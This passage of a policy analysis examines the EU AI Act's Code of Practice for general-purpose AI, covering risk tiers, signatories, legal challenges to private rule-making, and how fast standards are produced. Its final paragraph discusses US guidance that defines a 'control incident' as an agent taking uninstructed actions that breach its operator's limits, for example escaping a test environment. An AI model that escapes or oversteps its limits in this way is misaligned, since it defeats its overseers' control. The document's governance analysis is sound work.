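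| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Level of detail, in proportion to severity |

The code gives companies the most discretion in deciding what risk is acceptable, though within limits. For the four compulsory risks, a company must base its risk tiers on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company must also explain how its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable. But the Chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no limit on how much a model may help a novice, and it does not specify how large the safety margin must be. A company whose model passes its top tier must write a higher one, and the Chapter does not prevent it from then deciding that the risk is still acceptable.

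The Chapter requires the company to investigate *t*, the right stringency for its safeguards in the earlier worked example, and to record what it finds. It also sets a minimum standard for the quality of testing and, less firmly, for security. The only minimum standard for safeguards against a particular danger is the word "acceptable". How strict that standard is depends on whether the AI Office is able and willing to tell a company that its judgement is wrong.

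The requirement to follow the state of the art limits a company's choices more than any other part of the code. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers accept as the best methods at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". For example, most companies might test for biological risk with written questions, and a university might then show that trials with novices reveal dangers that the questions miss. The written questions may still be best practice because the industry accepts them, but the trials would be the state of the art. Signatories would then generally have to use the trials or something at least as good, even if nobody had amended the code.

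The state-of-the-art requirement means that the standard changes as the science advances. A company also can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its rivals use the same one. But the requirement mostly governs how companies measure risk, while the Chapter requires only that the risk tiers themselves be "appropriate", which is a looser standard. The AI Office could still argue that a framework with a far more permissive biological tier than everyone else's is not state-of-the-art, because the requirement covers the framework as a whole. The companies do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so they influence the standard that applies to them.

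Two analyses from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the discretion is a practical problem. The AI governance research organisation GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and formats. Companies have also paid less attention to trusted access programmes, which may give selected users a version of the model with a different level of risk. GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and specify a response for each capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance or a revised code.

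*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office enforces rules using definitions that come partly from the companies. Deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation, or when to stop testing, involves a judgement about safety, and Martino Lena objects that companies do not have to disclose such judgements as decisions. This objection is slightly overstated for the Code's signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of "key decisions" in case it asks. But most of this material never reaches the public, and the Office has to know which decisions to ask about. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

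### A model close to the biological tier

Suppose a signatory plans to release a new model in four months. Its framework has a tier for models that give novices meaningful help in making a known pathogen. During training, the model scores just below the level the company associates with this tier on a routine automated test.

The company must now consider whether to test more deeply at once or to bring forward the full assessment, which it must complete before release in any case. If it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures before continuing development.

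The Chapter doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office, or anyone else outside, when a test result comes close to a tier. The Office may have had some warning, because the framework includes a forecast of when the company will pass its highest tier, and reports on existing models outline how the next ones may differ. If the company rewrites its framework in response to the test, it must give the Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

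Then the company runs the full tests, perhaps including an uplift trial with novices. The tests have to match the skills and tools of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios, and the company has to bring in outside evaluators. Finding evaluators and having them run their tests will take eight weeks, or about half of the time before release, if the company advertises for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators another 20. It can skip the first four weeks if it already has an evaluator under contract.

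Suppose the trial again puts the model just below the tier. The company must still add a safety margin for such things as imperfect testing. If the margin moves the estimate into the tier, the company needs the safeguards its framework lists for that tier, perhaps a filter on questions about pathogens and tighter security. It must check that the filter withstands attempts to bypass it, and then repeat the assessment. If the risk is still unacceptable under the company's own criteria, the company must not release the model.

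If the risk is acceptable, the company sends the Model Report to the AI Office by release day. It does not need the Office's approval. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can let the company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for release. Officials might then see the complete test results three weeks after customers start using the model.

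After release, the company monitors how people use the model and updates the report when its justification no longer holds. If someone used the model to make a pathogen and a person died, the company would have to send an initial incident report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

The last step before release is probably the weakest. The company applies its own criteria to results that it largely produced, and the regulator reads the outcome when the model is already on sale. The Commission can then demand documents, run its own evaluation or request corrective measures, but it would be intervening against a product that already has customers.

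### What a signature is worth

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that enforcement of the Act's duties starts on 2 August 2026 and that models released before August 2025 get another year.

Since those duties apply either way, a signature mainly changes what the European Commission looks at. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, and describes increased trust as one of the benefits. It also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the code merely because they had not carried out every measure straight after signing. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how they meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

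This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard, Article 55 gives it that presumption for the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company that follows the code has only a recognised way of demonstrating compliance, and the Chapter says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The Commission's promise to concentrate on adherence is an enforcement policy, and the Commission notes about its guidelines on these models that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Following the code and following a standard may have much the same effect in ordinary years. The difference would matter if, after a disaster, the Commission wanted to argue that a company had broken the law despite following the code.

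Article 55 lets companies rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published, so the code is in principle a temporary substitute.

The benefits also depend on an official finding that the code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They judged only the text, so their finding is not evidence that companies follow the code or that it reduces risk.

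Some companies have tried to show that they follow the code. As enforcement approached, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with it (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is OpenAI's own account, but a false one would be riskier now that the AI Office can ask for the documents. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

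### Signatories and refusals

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its April list had 28 names. Eight of those had since disappeared, including Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing, and one company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight is a frontier developer. They may have withdrawn, which a company can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they did not belong on the list.

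The Safety and Security Chapter's duties matter only for the few companies with systemic-risk models. Other companies can sign it too, but doing so requires little of them, so the total number of signatories is a poor measure of the Chapter's reach. Most of the leading American developers have accepted it, but Meta has not, and neither has any well-known Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

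xAI signed only the code's Safety and Security Chapter. It had criticised the copyright provisions as overreach, and it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For frontier safety, this is nearly as good as a full signature, because the chapter xAI signed is the one that deals with dangerous capabilities.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code, a decision announced in July 2025 by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe.

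The complaint about scope has some basis in the text. Article 55 requires evaluation, but it does not mention independent external evaluators, forecasts of when a model will pass the next tier, or a board committee on risk. A defender of the code can reply that the article's four duties are so general that somebody has to specify the details, and that Meta is free to do so differently. But the Commission wants non-signatories to measure themselves against the code anyway, which limits that freedom. There is a separate dispute over whether the drafters could lawfully add so much.

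By refusing to sign the code, Meta has avoided a written promise to follow each measure, but has probably also given up a say in how the AI Office interprets them. The signatories have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to make application of the code consistent. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported that the code had 29 signatories at its launch, counting xAI but not Meta. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on how people actually use models could improve monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

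A body like this can settle practical questions the drafters left open, such as what counts as adequate monitoring. It also gives companies another chance to influence the meaning of words like "appropriate" and "adequate", on which their duties depend. The AI Office chairs the body, but this limits the companies' influence only if its staff know enough to disagree with them.

### What the chairs asked for

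On the day of publication, the experts who led the drafting called the text the best framework of its kind in the world. But they did not think it would be enough, and their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, also set out what the Commission would have to do to make the system work.

The chairs wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies could predict when the rules would change. The Commission has agreed to a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. The chairs also asked for continuing guidance on how to comply, and the October 2026 report on responsibilities is one example.

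They wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The European Commission describes no such procedure, and its description of ordinary updates would rule one out, because signatories receive any new text "for their consideration" and the Commission then invites them to sign it. If researchers discovered a serious gap in the code, the AI Office could issue guidance at once, but a signatory that disliked a formal amendment could decline to sign it. The requirement to follow the state of the art makes this less of a problem for testing methods. It would help less if the gap were a missing category of risk or a deadline that was too long.

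The chairs drafted the Chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Only a handful of models exceeded this threshold when the Act passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Rules meant for frontier companies could then apply to firms well behind the frontier, and the AI Office would have to divide its attention among all of them. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, making it easier for companies to contest the presumption, or using other measures such as capabilities. The July 2026 amendments did not change the articles on systemic-risk models, so the legislature has not narrowed the scope.

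Their most concrete demand was for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with faster recruitment and higher pay for technical experts. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it has no regulation to enforce. They also proposed a foresight unit, because the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

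In July 2026 the legislature responded with a new provision that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The provision specifies no headcount and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

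## Legal analysis of who may set the standard

The experts who drafted the European code added details, such as outside evaluation, that Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention. Meta's complaint about this is partly self-interested, but lawyers without Meta's commercial interest have raised a broader version of it. They ask whether lawmaking power has passed to unelected people if a voluntary text determines in practice what a law requires.

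### European rulings on private rule-makers

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with a similar problem in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private bodies to run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. Under the *Meroni* ruling, a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it supervises, but not discretion so wide that the recipient ends up making policy. The Court has since relaxed this limit somewhat. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets authority ban short selling in emergencies, because legislation set the conditions and courts could review the bans.

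Setting the number of days allowed for an incident report would probably pass this test, but deciding how much help a model may give with a pathogen looks much more like policy.

In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private standards body, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone that swelled and cracked the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to read the European standard for the stone. The Commission had requested that standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard gets its legal effect from this citation.

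If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies sell their texts. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused on copyright grounds. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the grounds for refusal. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards. The AI code doesn't have this problem because it is free to read online.

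### The case against the third draft

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers applied the case law on standards to the code's third draft. He had little doubt that the Court would treat the code as part of EU law too. The drafting process and the code's content would then both have to respect the rule of law, and he argued that neither did.

Ebers's argument relied on companies gaining a presumption of conformity by following an approved code. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* assumed the same. But Article 55 attaches the presumption only to harmonised standards, and lawmakers removed any doubt when they amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting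 no such presumption. The comparison with the Irish building standard is therefore much weaker than Ebers thought.

Ebers's procedural complaints have held up better, though not all of them. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, whereas only the vague Article 56 governs codes. He objected that ten experts, some from outside Europe, were coordinating nearly 1,000 participants on a very short timetable, without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states.

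The point about member states was overstated. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offered their representatives dedicated workshops, and the AI Board, which includes every member state, had to help assess the finished code. But since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission makes that assessment itself and need only take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so member states now have less control than when Ebers wrote.

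The European Parliament had no role in drafting the code of practice. But a year after the code appeared, Parliament and the Council reopened Article 56 of the AI Act and confirmed that companies may rely on a code the Commission has found adequate. Elected lawmakers have therefore endorsed the arrangement, although they never voted on the individual commitments.

Ebers thought the large number of participants unwieldy, while MediaLaws objects that they had hardly any influence. The four working groups had about 300 members each. Members could answer polls and questionnaires, and up to ten preselected people could speak at a meeting, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the whole text. AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs, and the process paused after the third draft for further consultations with them. MediaLaws reports that civil society groups received no such invitation,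 although the Commission's page on the third draft had said that the chairs planned to invite them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also record concerns that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text.

This is a serious objection to the code's legitimacy but probably a poor ground for a lawsuit. MediaLaws attributes the phrase "involvement of all interested parties" to Article 56, but the phrase is not in the article, which only calls for codes to take account of those parties' needs and interests. Article 56 permits participation but does not require it, and rules this loose are hard to break.

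Ebers also gave examples of duties that the code's drafters had added to those in the Act. The final code keeps the most important one, outside evaluation before release, with exceptions. A recital of the Act, which helps to interpret the binding articles, mentions "independent external testing" as an alternative to internal testing, so Ebers is right that the Act does not clearly require outside evaluation. Of his copyright examples, the final code dropped a measure on checking whether data that others had collected came from a crawler that respected website owners' wishes, but kept one on preventing models from producing infringing output.

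Ebers concluded that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the draft code by an implementing act, which can carry out a law but not add to it. That risk has largely passed because the Commission no longer approves codes this way. But it can still issue common rules by implementing act if a code proves inadequate. If it copied the requirement for outside evaluators into those rules, Ebers's objection would apply in full.

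Ebers stressed that he was not asking whether the added duties were reasonable. Legal analysis can establish who had the authority to demand an outside test, who is accountable for that demand, and how likely a court is to annul a penalty based on it. It can't establish whether outside testers find dangers that a company's own staff miss. A court's decision to annul or uphold a fine for skipping a test would not show whether the test could have prevented an attack.

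### How free companies are to refuse

Defenders of the code answer most of these objections by saying that it binds no one. A company may decline to sign and instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Suppose a developer that has not signed the code tests its models for biological risk with a skilled internal team and no outside evaluators. Article 55 does not forbid this. A signatory that hired an outside evaluator can cite the code, but the non-signatory has to make its own argument that an internal team is enough. The European Commission, which has already declared the code adequate, judges that argument. If it rejects the argument, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can then challenge the fine before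 the Court of Justice, which would have to decide what Article 55 requires rather than what the code requires.

The defenders' answer is thus correct in law, but relying on it could take years of litigation. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Commission's promise to signatories of "a reduced administrative burden", which means that companies that refuse to sign face a heavier one. Smaller developers probably can't handle that burden as Meta can, so the code is close to compulsory for them.

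Even so, the Commission, not the experts who wrote the code, decides whether an alternative is adequate, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. Power over the meaning of Article 55 has moved from the legislature mostly to officials, which is common in modern government, and only partly to the drafters.

The code's weak legal status also makes it hard to challenge. EU courts normally annul only acts that have legal effects, and a voluntary text by outside experts almost certainly has too few to qualify. Courts may therefore not examine the code until a provider challenges a fine. The Commission can reduce the risk of losing such a case by basing its decision on Article 55 itself and using the code only as evidence of what a careful developer does.

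### Policy choices in technical language

Kutterer and Karathanasis look for policy decisions hidden in undefined legal terms. Their main example is the Commission's power, since repealed, to give a code "general validity". German labour law has a similar power, which lets the state extend a collective agreement to every employer in an industry. If "general validity" worked the same way, the Commission could have imposed the code on Meta. On a narrower reading, borrowed from data protection law, the phrase meant only that the code applied throughout the EU. The Commission had not said which reading it preferred, so companies had to decide whether to take part without knowing whether the code might bind everyone.

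Kutterer and Karathanasis raised another concern that still applies. Some commitments in the voluntary code may go further than the law, and companies have less reason to offer these if the Commission enforces them as strictly as the legal minimum. To avoid this, they suggested a "firewall" between the extra commitments and the legal minimum, so that falling short on an extra commitment would not lead to a penalty. The Commission's policy of focusing on adherence to the code as a whole does not separate the two. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so signing has at least one legal consequence.

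Technical provisions can also contain value judgements. For example, the code exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation, but allows benchmark gains only if they add no material risk. Whether added risk is material depends on how much additional danger the public should accept without an independent check.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act lets private actors decide what counts as a systemic risk. The legislature set a computing threshold for deciding which models count as risky, but left the question of which harms matter to the code and the companies' own assessments. Carey expects companies, as the main experts, to favour risks that they can measure and model. For example, the drafts he studied put fundamental rights on a list of risks for companies to consider, while other risks were compulsory.

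The final code has the same structure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code lists fundamental rights among its broader types of risk, not among the four compulsory ones. A company may therefore conclude that large-scale discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

The omission of discrimination from the compulsory risks is weaker evidence of company influence than it seems. Harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, although it is at least as hard to measure. Independent experts drew up the list, even if companies lobbied them. The legislature is also partly responsible, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues blame this definition for the absence of equity from the specified risks, since much weaker models can discriminate too. Carey's argument is more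 convincing about the next stage, when each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### What a harmonised standard would change

Replacing the code with a harmonised standard would solve some of the legal problems. A regulation would govern the drafting, consultants for the Commission would check the text against the Act, and courts could interpret the standard.

But private industry would probably have more influence over a standard than it had over the code. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European committee for AI standards draws its members largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the money or awareness to take part. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), questions of ethics and fundamental rights end up in non-binding technical reports because of the standards bodies' rules. A standard could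 therefore have a sounder legal basis than the code but leave out more of what Carey wants included.

### The American limits

In the United States, the main limit on private lawmaking comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners agree on hours and wages that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court struck this down, mainly because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Congress then let private boards propose coal prices that a public commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld that scheme in 1940.

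The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates how much telephone carriers must pay into a fund for rural and low-income service, and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The Court held that this arrangement was lawful because the company only advises. Private experts may therefore draft a rule, as long as a public agency really decides whether to adopt it.

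US agencies often adopt private standards. A 1995 law directs them to use such standards where practical, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code binding on reactors. An agency usually proposes the standard as a rule, takes public comments and then names a particular edition. If the society revises its code, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule. This keeps the society from changing the law on its own, but it can leave reactors subject to an outdated text. Public.Resource.Org has fought over access to standards in the US too, and in 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed it to post standards that had become law, as long as it did so non-commercially.

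None of this prevents the White House from hosting a voluntary accord, because a promise without legal force delegates no public power. California's Senate Bill 53 also avoids the problem in *Carter*, because each company writes a framework that binds only itself. The FRONTIER Act would need more care. If a licensed verifier only reported its findings to an agency, the scheme would resemble the ones the Court has upheld. But if the verifier could block a model's release and no agency could overrule it, a developer would have a much stronger argument that Congress had given public power to a private company.

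## How quickly codes, expert bodies and legislatures produce standards

Supporters of codes usually accept such legal difficulties in exchange for speed. They expect a legislature to take years to write a technical rule that experts could write in months and revise when models change. Europe and California have now tried four ways of producing standards, so their dates can be compared.

| | Start | First text | Final text | Months from start to final text | First revision | State in early December 2026 |
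|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's general-purpose rules | April 2021, with the proposal for the whole Act | December 2022, in the Council's version | June 2024 | 38 | July 2026 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code | September 2024 | November 2024 | July 2025 | 9 | None known; review due by July 2027 | In use |
| European harmonised standards for AI | May 2023, with the Commission's request | Autumn 2025, first draft for public comment | July 2026, first standard only | 38 | None known | Others due by the end of 2026; none for frontier models |
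| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2025; duty to publish a framework added in July | September 2025 | 9 | Yearly advice on its definitions due from January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

Judging by these dates, the choice between a code and a statute does not explain the difference in speed, because California's legislature worked as fast as Europe's experts and Europe's standards bodies took as long as its legislature.

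The code's drafters published three drafts, in November, December and March, before the final text of 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They missed the Act's target of 2 May by ten weeks. They also made large changes late in the process. The March draft had 16 commitments for the most capable models, according to the European Commission, and the final Safety and Security Chapter has ten.

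The code's drafters could start quickly because the Act already existed. Counting from the Act's proposal, companies waited 51 months for a detailed text and 64 months for enforcement to begin. A code backed by law can't be produced faster than the law itself, unless the law was already passed for other reasons.

SB 53's nine months also make the legislature look faster than it was. The same senator had introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, and the two attempts together took about 20 months. SB 53 also leaves most technical choices to the companies, so legislators had less to write. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, was still examining how California should implement it.

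The legislature acted faster on general-purpose models than the Act's 38 months suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added the separate regime for these models late in the negotiations. The final text came 18 months after the Council's version.

### Why the harmonised standards are late

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The European Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Working groups write a draft, and national members and others can comment on it in a public "Enquiry". A formal vote normally follows. The Commission checks the published standard against the EU AI Act before citing it.

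In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to emergency measures to speed up the standards supporting the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft's Enquiry went well, the committee could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. By November, the Commission was pressing for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called "long-overdue".

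To go faster, the standards bodies moved towards the EU code's method, in which a small group writes the text and everyone else comments. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. Their worry is understandable, because broad consensus is one of a standard's main advantages over the code. The older method also had critics. An outside group questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts, and the matter later reached the European Ombudsman.

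The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It includes no method for testing a frontier model for biological risk. In May 2026 the European Commission said the standards then in development were specifically for high-risk systems.

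If the Commission requested a frontier standard today and the work again took 38 months, the standard would be ready in early 2030. The code is legally a stopgap until a standard exists, but it could easily be the main text for the rest of the decade.

Slow standards can also delay a law that relies on them for its details. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. CMS had earlier linked proposals for a delay to the lack of standards.

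### How far the models moved in the meantime

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute measured how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed models on cyber tasks. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

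The gap matters because many safeguards, such as filters and access limits, work only while the company controls the model. Once an open model has the same ability, filtering the closed one achieves much less. At the 2025 pace, a dangerous cyber ability could have spread from the best closed models to open ones in about the nine months that the code's drafters needed. At the 2026 pace, this could happen five to nine times in 38 months.

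This is a rough measure of pace because it covers only cyber skills, and the gap may have narrowed because open developers sped up, even if the frontier did not. But the frontier also moved a lot. In July 2025 the code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. By April 2026 Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* as a new class of model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks. That was nine months after the code's publication, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties behind it.

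### How a fixed number ages

The Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, shows how a precise rule can become outdated. The threshold is attractive because developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers it a useful proxy for a model's capabilities.

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly what a good chip achieved in 2023. Ten thousand such chips would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and a hundred thousand would reach it in about three. As companies buy more and better chips, training runs of this size become common rather than a mark of the leading developers.

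Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, up from a handful when the Act passed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If growth is steady, interpolating between these figures gives about 50 to 80 models at the end of 2026.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it. Raising the threshold would exclude some models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also increase the number of dangerous models it misses.

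The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The code's chairs had urged a change, but the July 2026 amendments left the threshold as it was. In California, by contrast, a state department can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the legislature has to pass them.

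The European threshold has therefore become outdated, even though the procedure for updating it is fairly quick. Someone also has to decide to start that procedure, and any change would either release some companies from their duties or impose duties on new ones.

### The expert bodies that could do the work

Three organisations already publish advice on evaluation and mitigation, and none of them can make a developer follow it.

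Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund it, and outsiders have no vote on what it publishes. Its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that the measurement of AI safety is still relatively immature. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for biological, cyber and other dangerous capabilities, and describes itself as a snapshot of a rapidly advancing field. Another Forum report describes the mitigations its members use or are researching, and their known limitations, but leaves out company security, risk governance and safety culture.

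The Forum probably knows better than anyone what the leading companies do. But it mostly records best practice, whereas signatories to the EU code are generally expected to meet the state of the art. The Forum is also funded by its members, so it has little reason to publish a standard that one of them fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, and its staff include technical experts hired from the industry. In October 2026 it announced a plan to develop best practice with developers and others. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress in AI has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute hopes its advice could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to mandate anything.

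So far, the UK AI Security Institute may have influenced practice more through software than through documents. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free framework for running evaluations (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A shared tool can make results easier to compare before anyone has agreed on a written standard.

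The institute has no legal power to see new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, which is a long gap given that the EU code uses 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of enough time for most outside tests. If the institute lost access for longer, it would soon be writing standards for models it had not examined.

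The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. It is a federally funded part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the tasks of testing models under voluntary agreements and helping industry develop voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it is not a neutral candidate to write rules for Europe.

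Outside organisations can join a separate NIST consortium, which has six task groups, including one on testing and evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) would give a centre for AI security within NIST a basis in law, making the centre harder for an administration to abolish or redirect.

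CAISSI also gives outsiders the clearest chance to object, because it puts drafts out for public comment. Consultation makes a standard more legitimate but usually delays it. CAISSI's draft on evaluating uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to the NIST publications list, so the final text will come more than three years after the first company framework.

International agreement takes time too. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network in 2024 and completed their first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

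### First drafts and revisions

Drafting a code quickly is much less useful if nobody updates it, and the EU code appears not to have been amended since July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Safety and Security Chapter still had the July 2025 text on 29 August 2026. The third draft included an appendix advising the AI Office on how to review and adapt the code, but the first review is not due until July 2027.

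The legislature has already amended the Act, through changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law about eight months later, in July 2026. The Act therefore changed before the code did, the reverse of what one would expect from the argument for delegation. This is only one case, and much of the amending law simplified or postponed duties; postponing a rule takes much less expertise than rewriting a biological test.

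The code's state-of-the-art requirement may well keep testing methods current without amendments. But the evidence for that would be in unpublished reports to the AI Office, so outsiders can't check how much the standard has changed.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a good test of whether the code has kept up with the technology. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is tacitly based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at release and fairly stable risks afterwards, and agents fit neither assumption well. The code suits agents better because signatories must address loss of control and are also expected to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. Giving a model new tools can also trigger further tests.

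The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave more specific advice on agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents, including how to monitor them, shut them down and notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An agent's escape from a test environment would meet this definition even if it did no damage. The EU code might not require a company to report such an escape unless it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach or caused serious harm.

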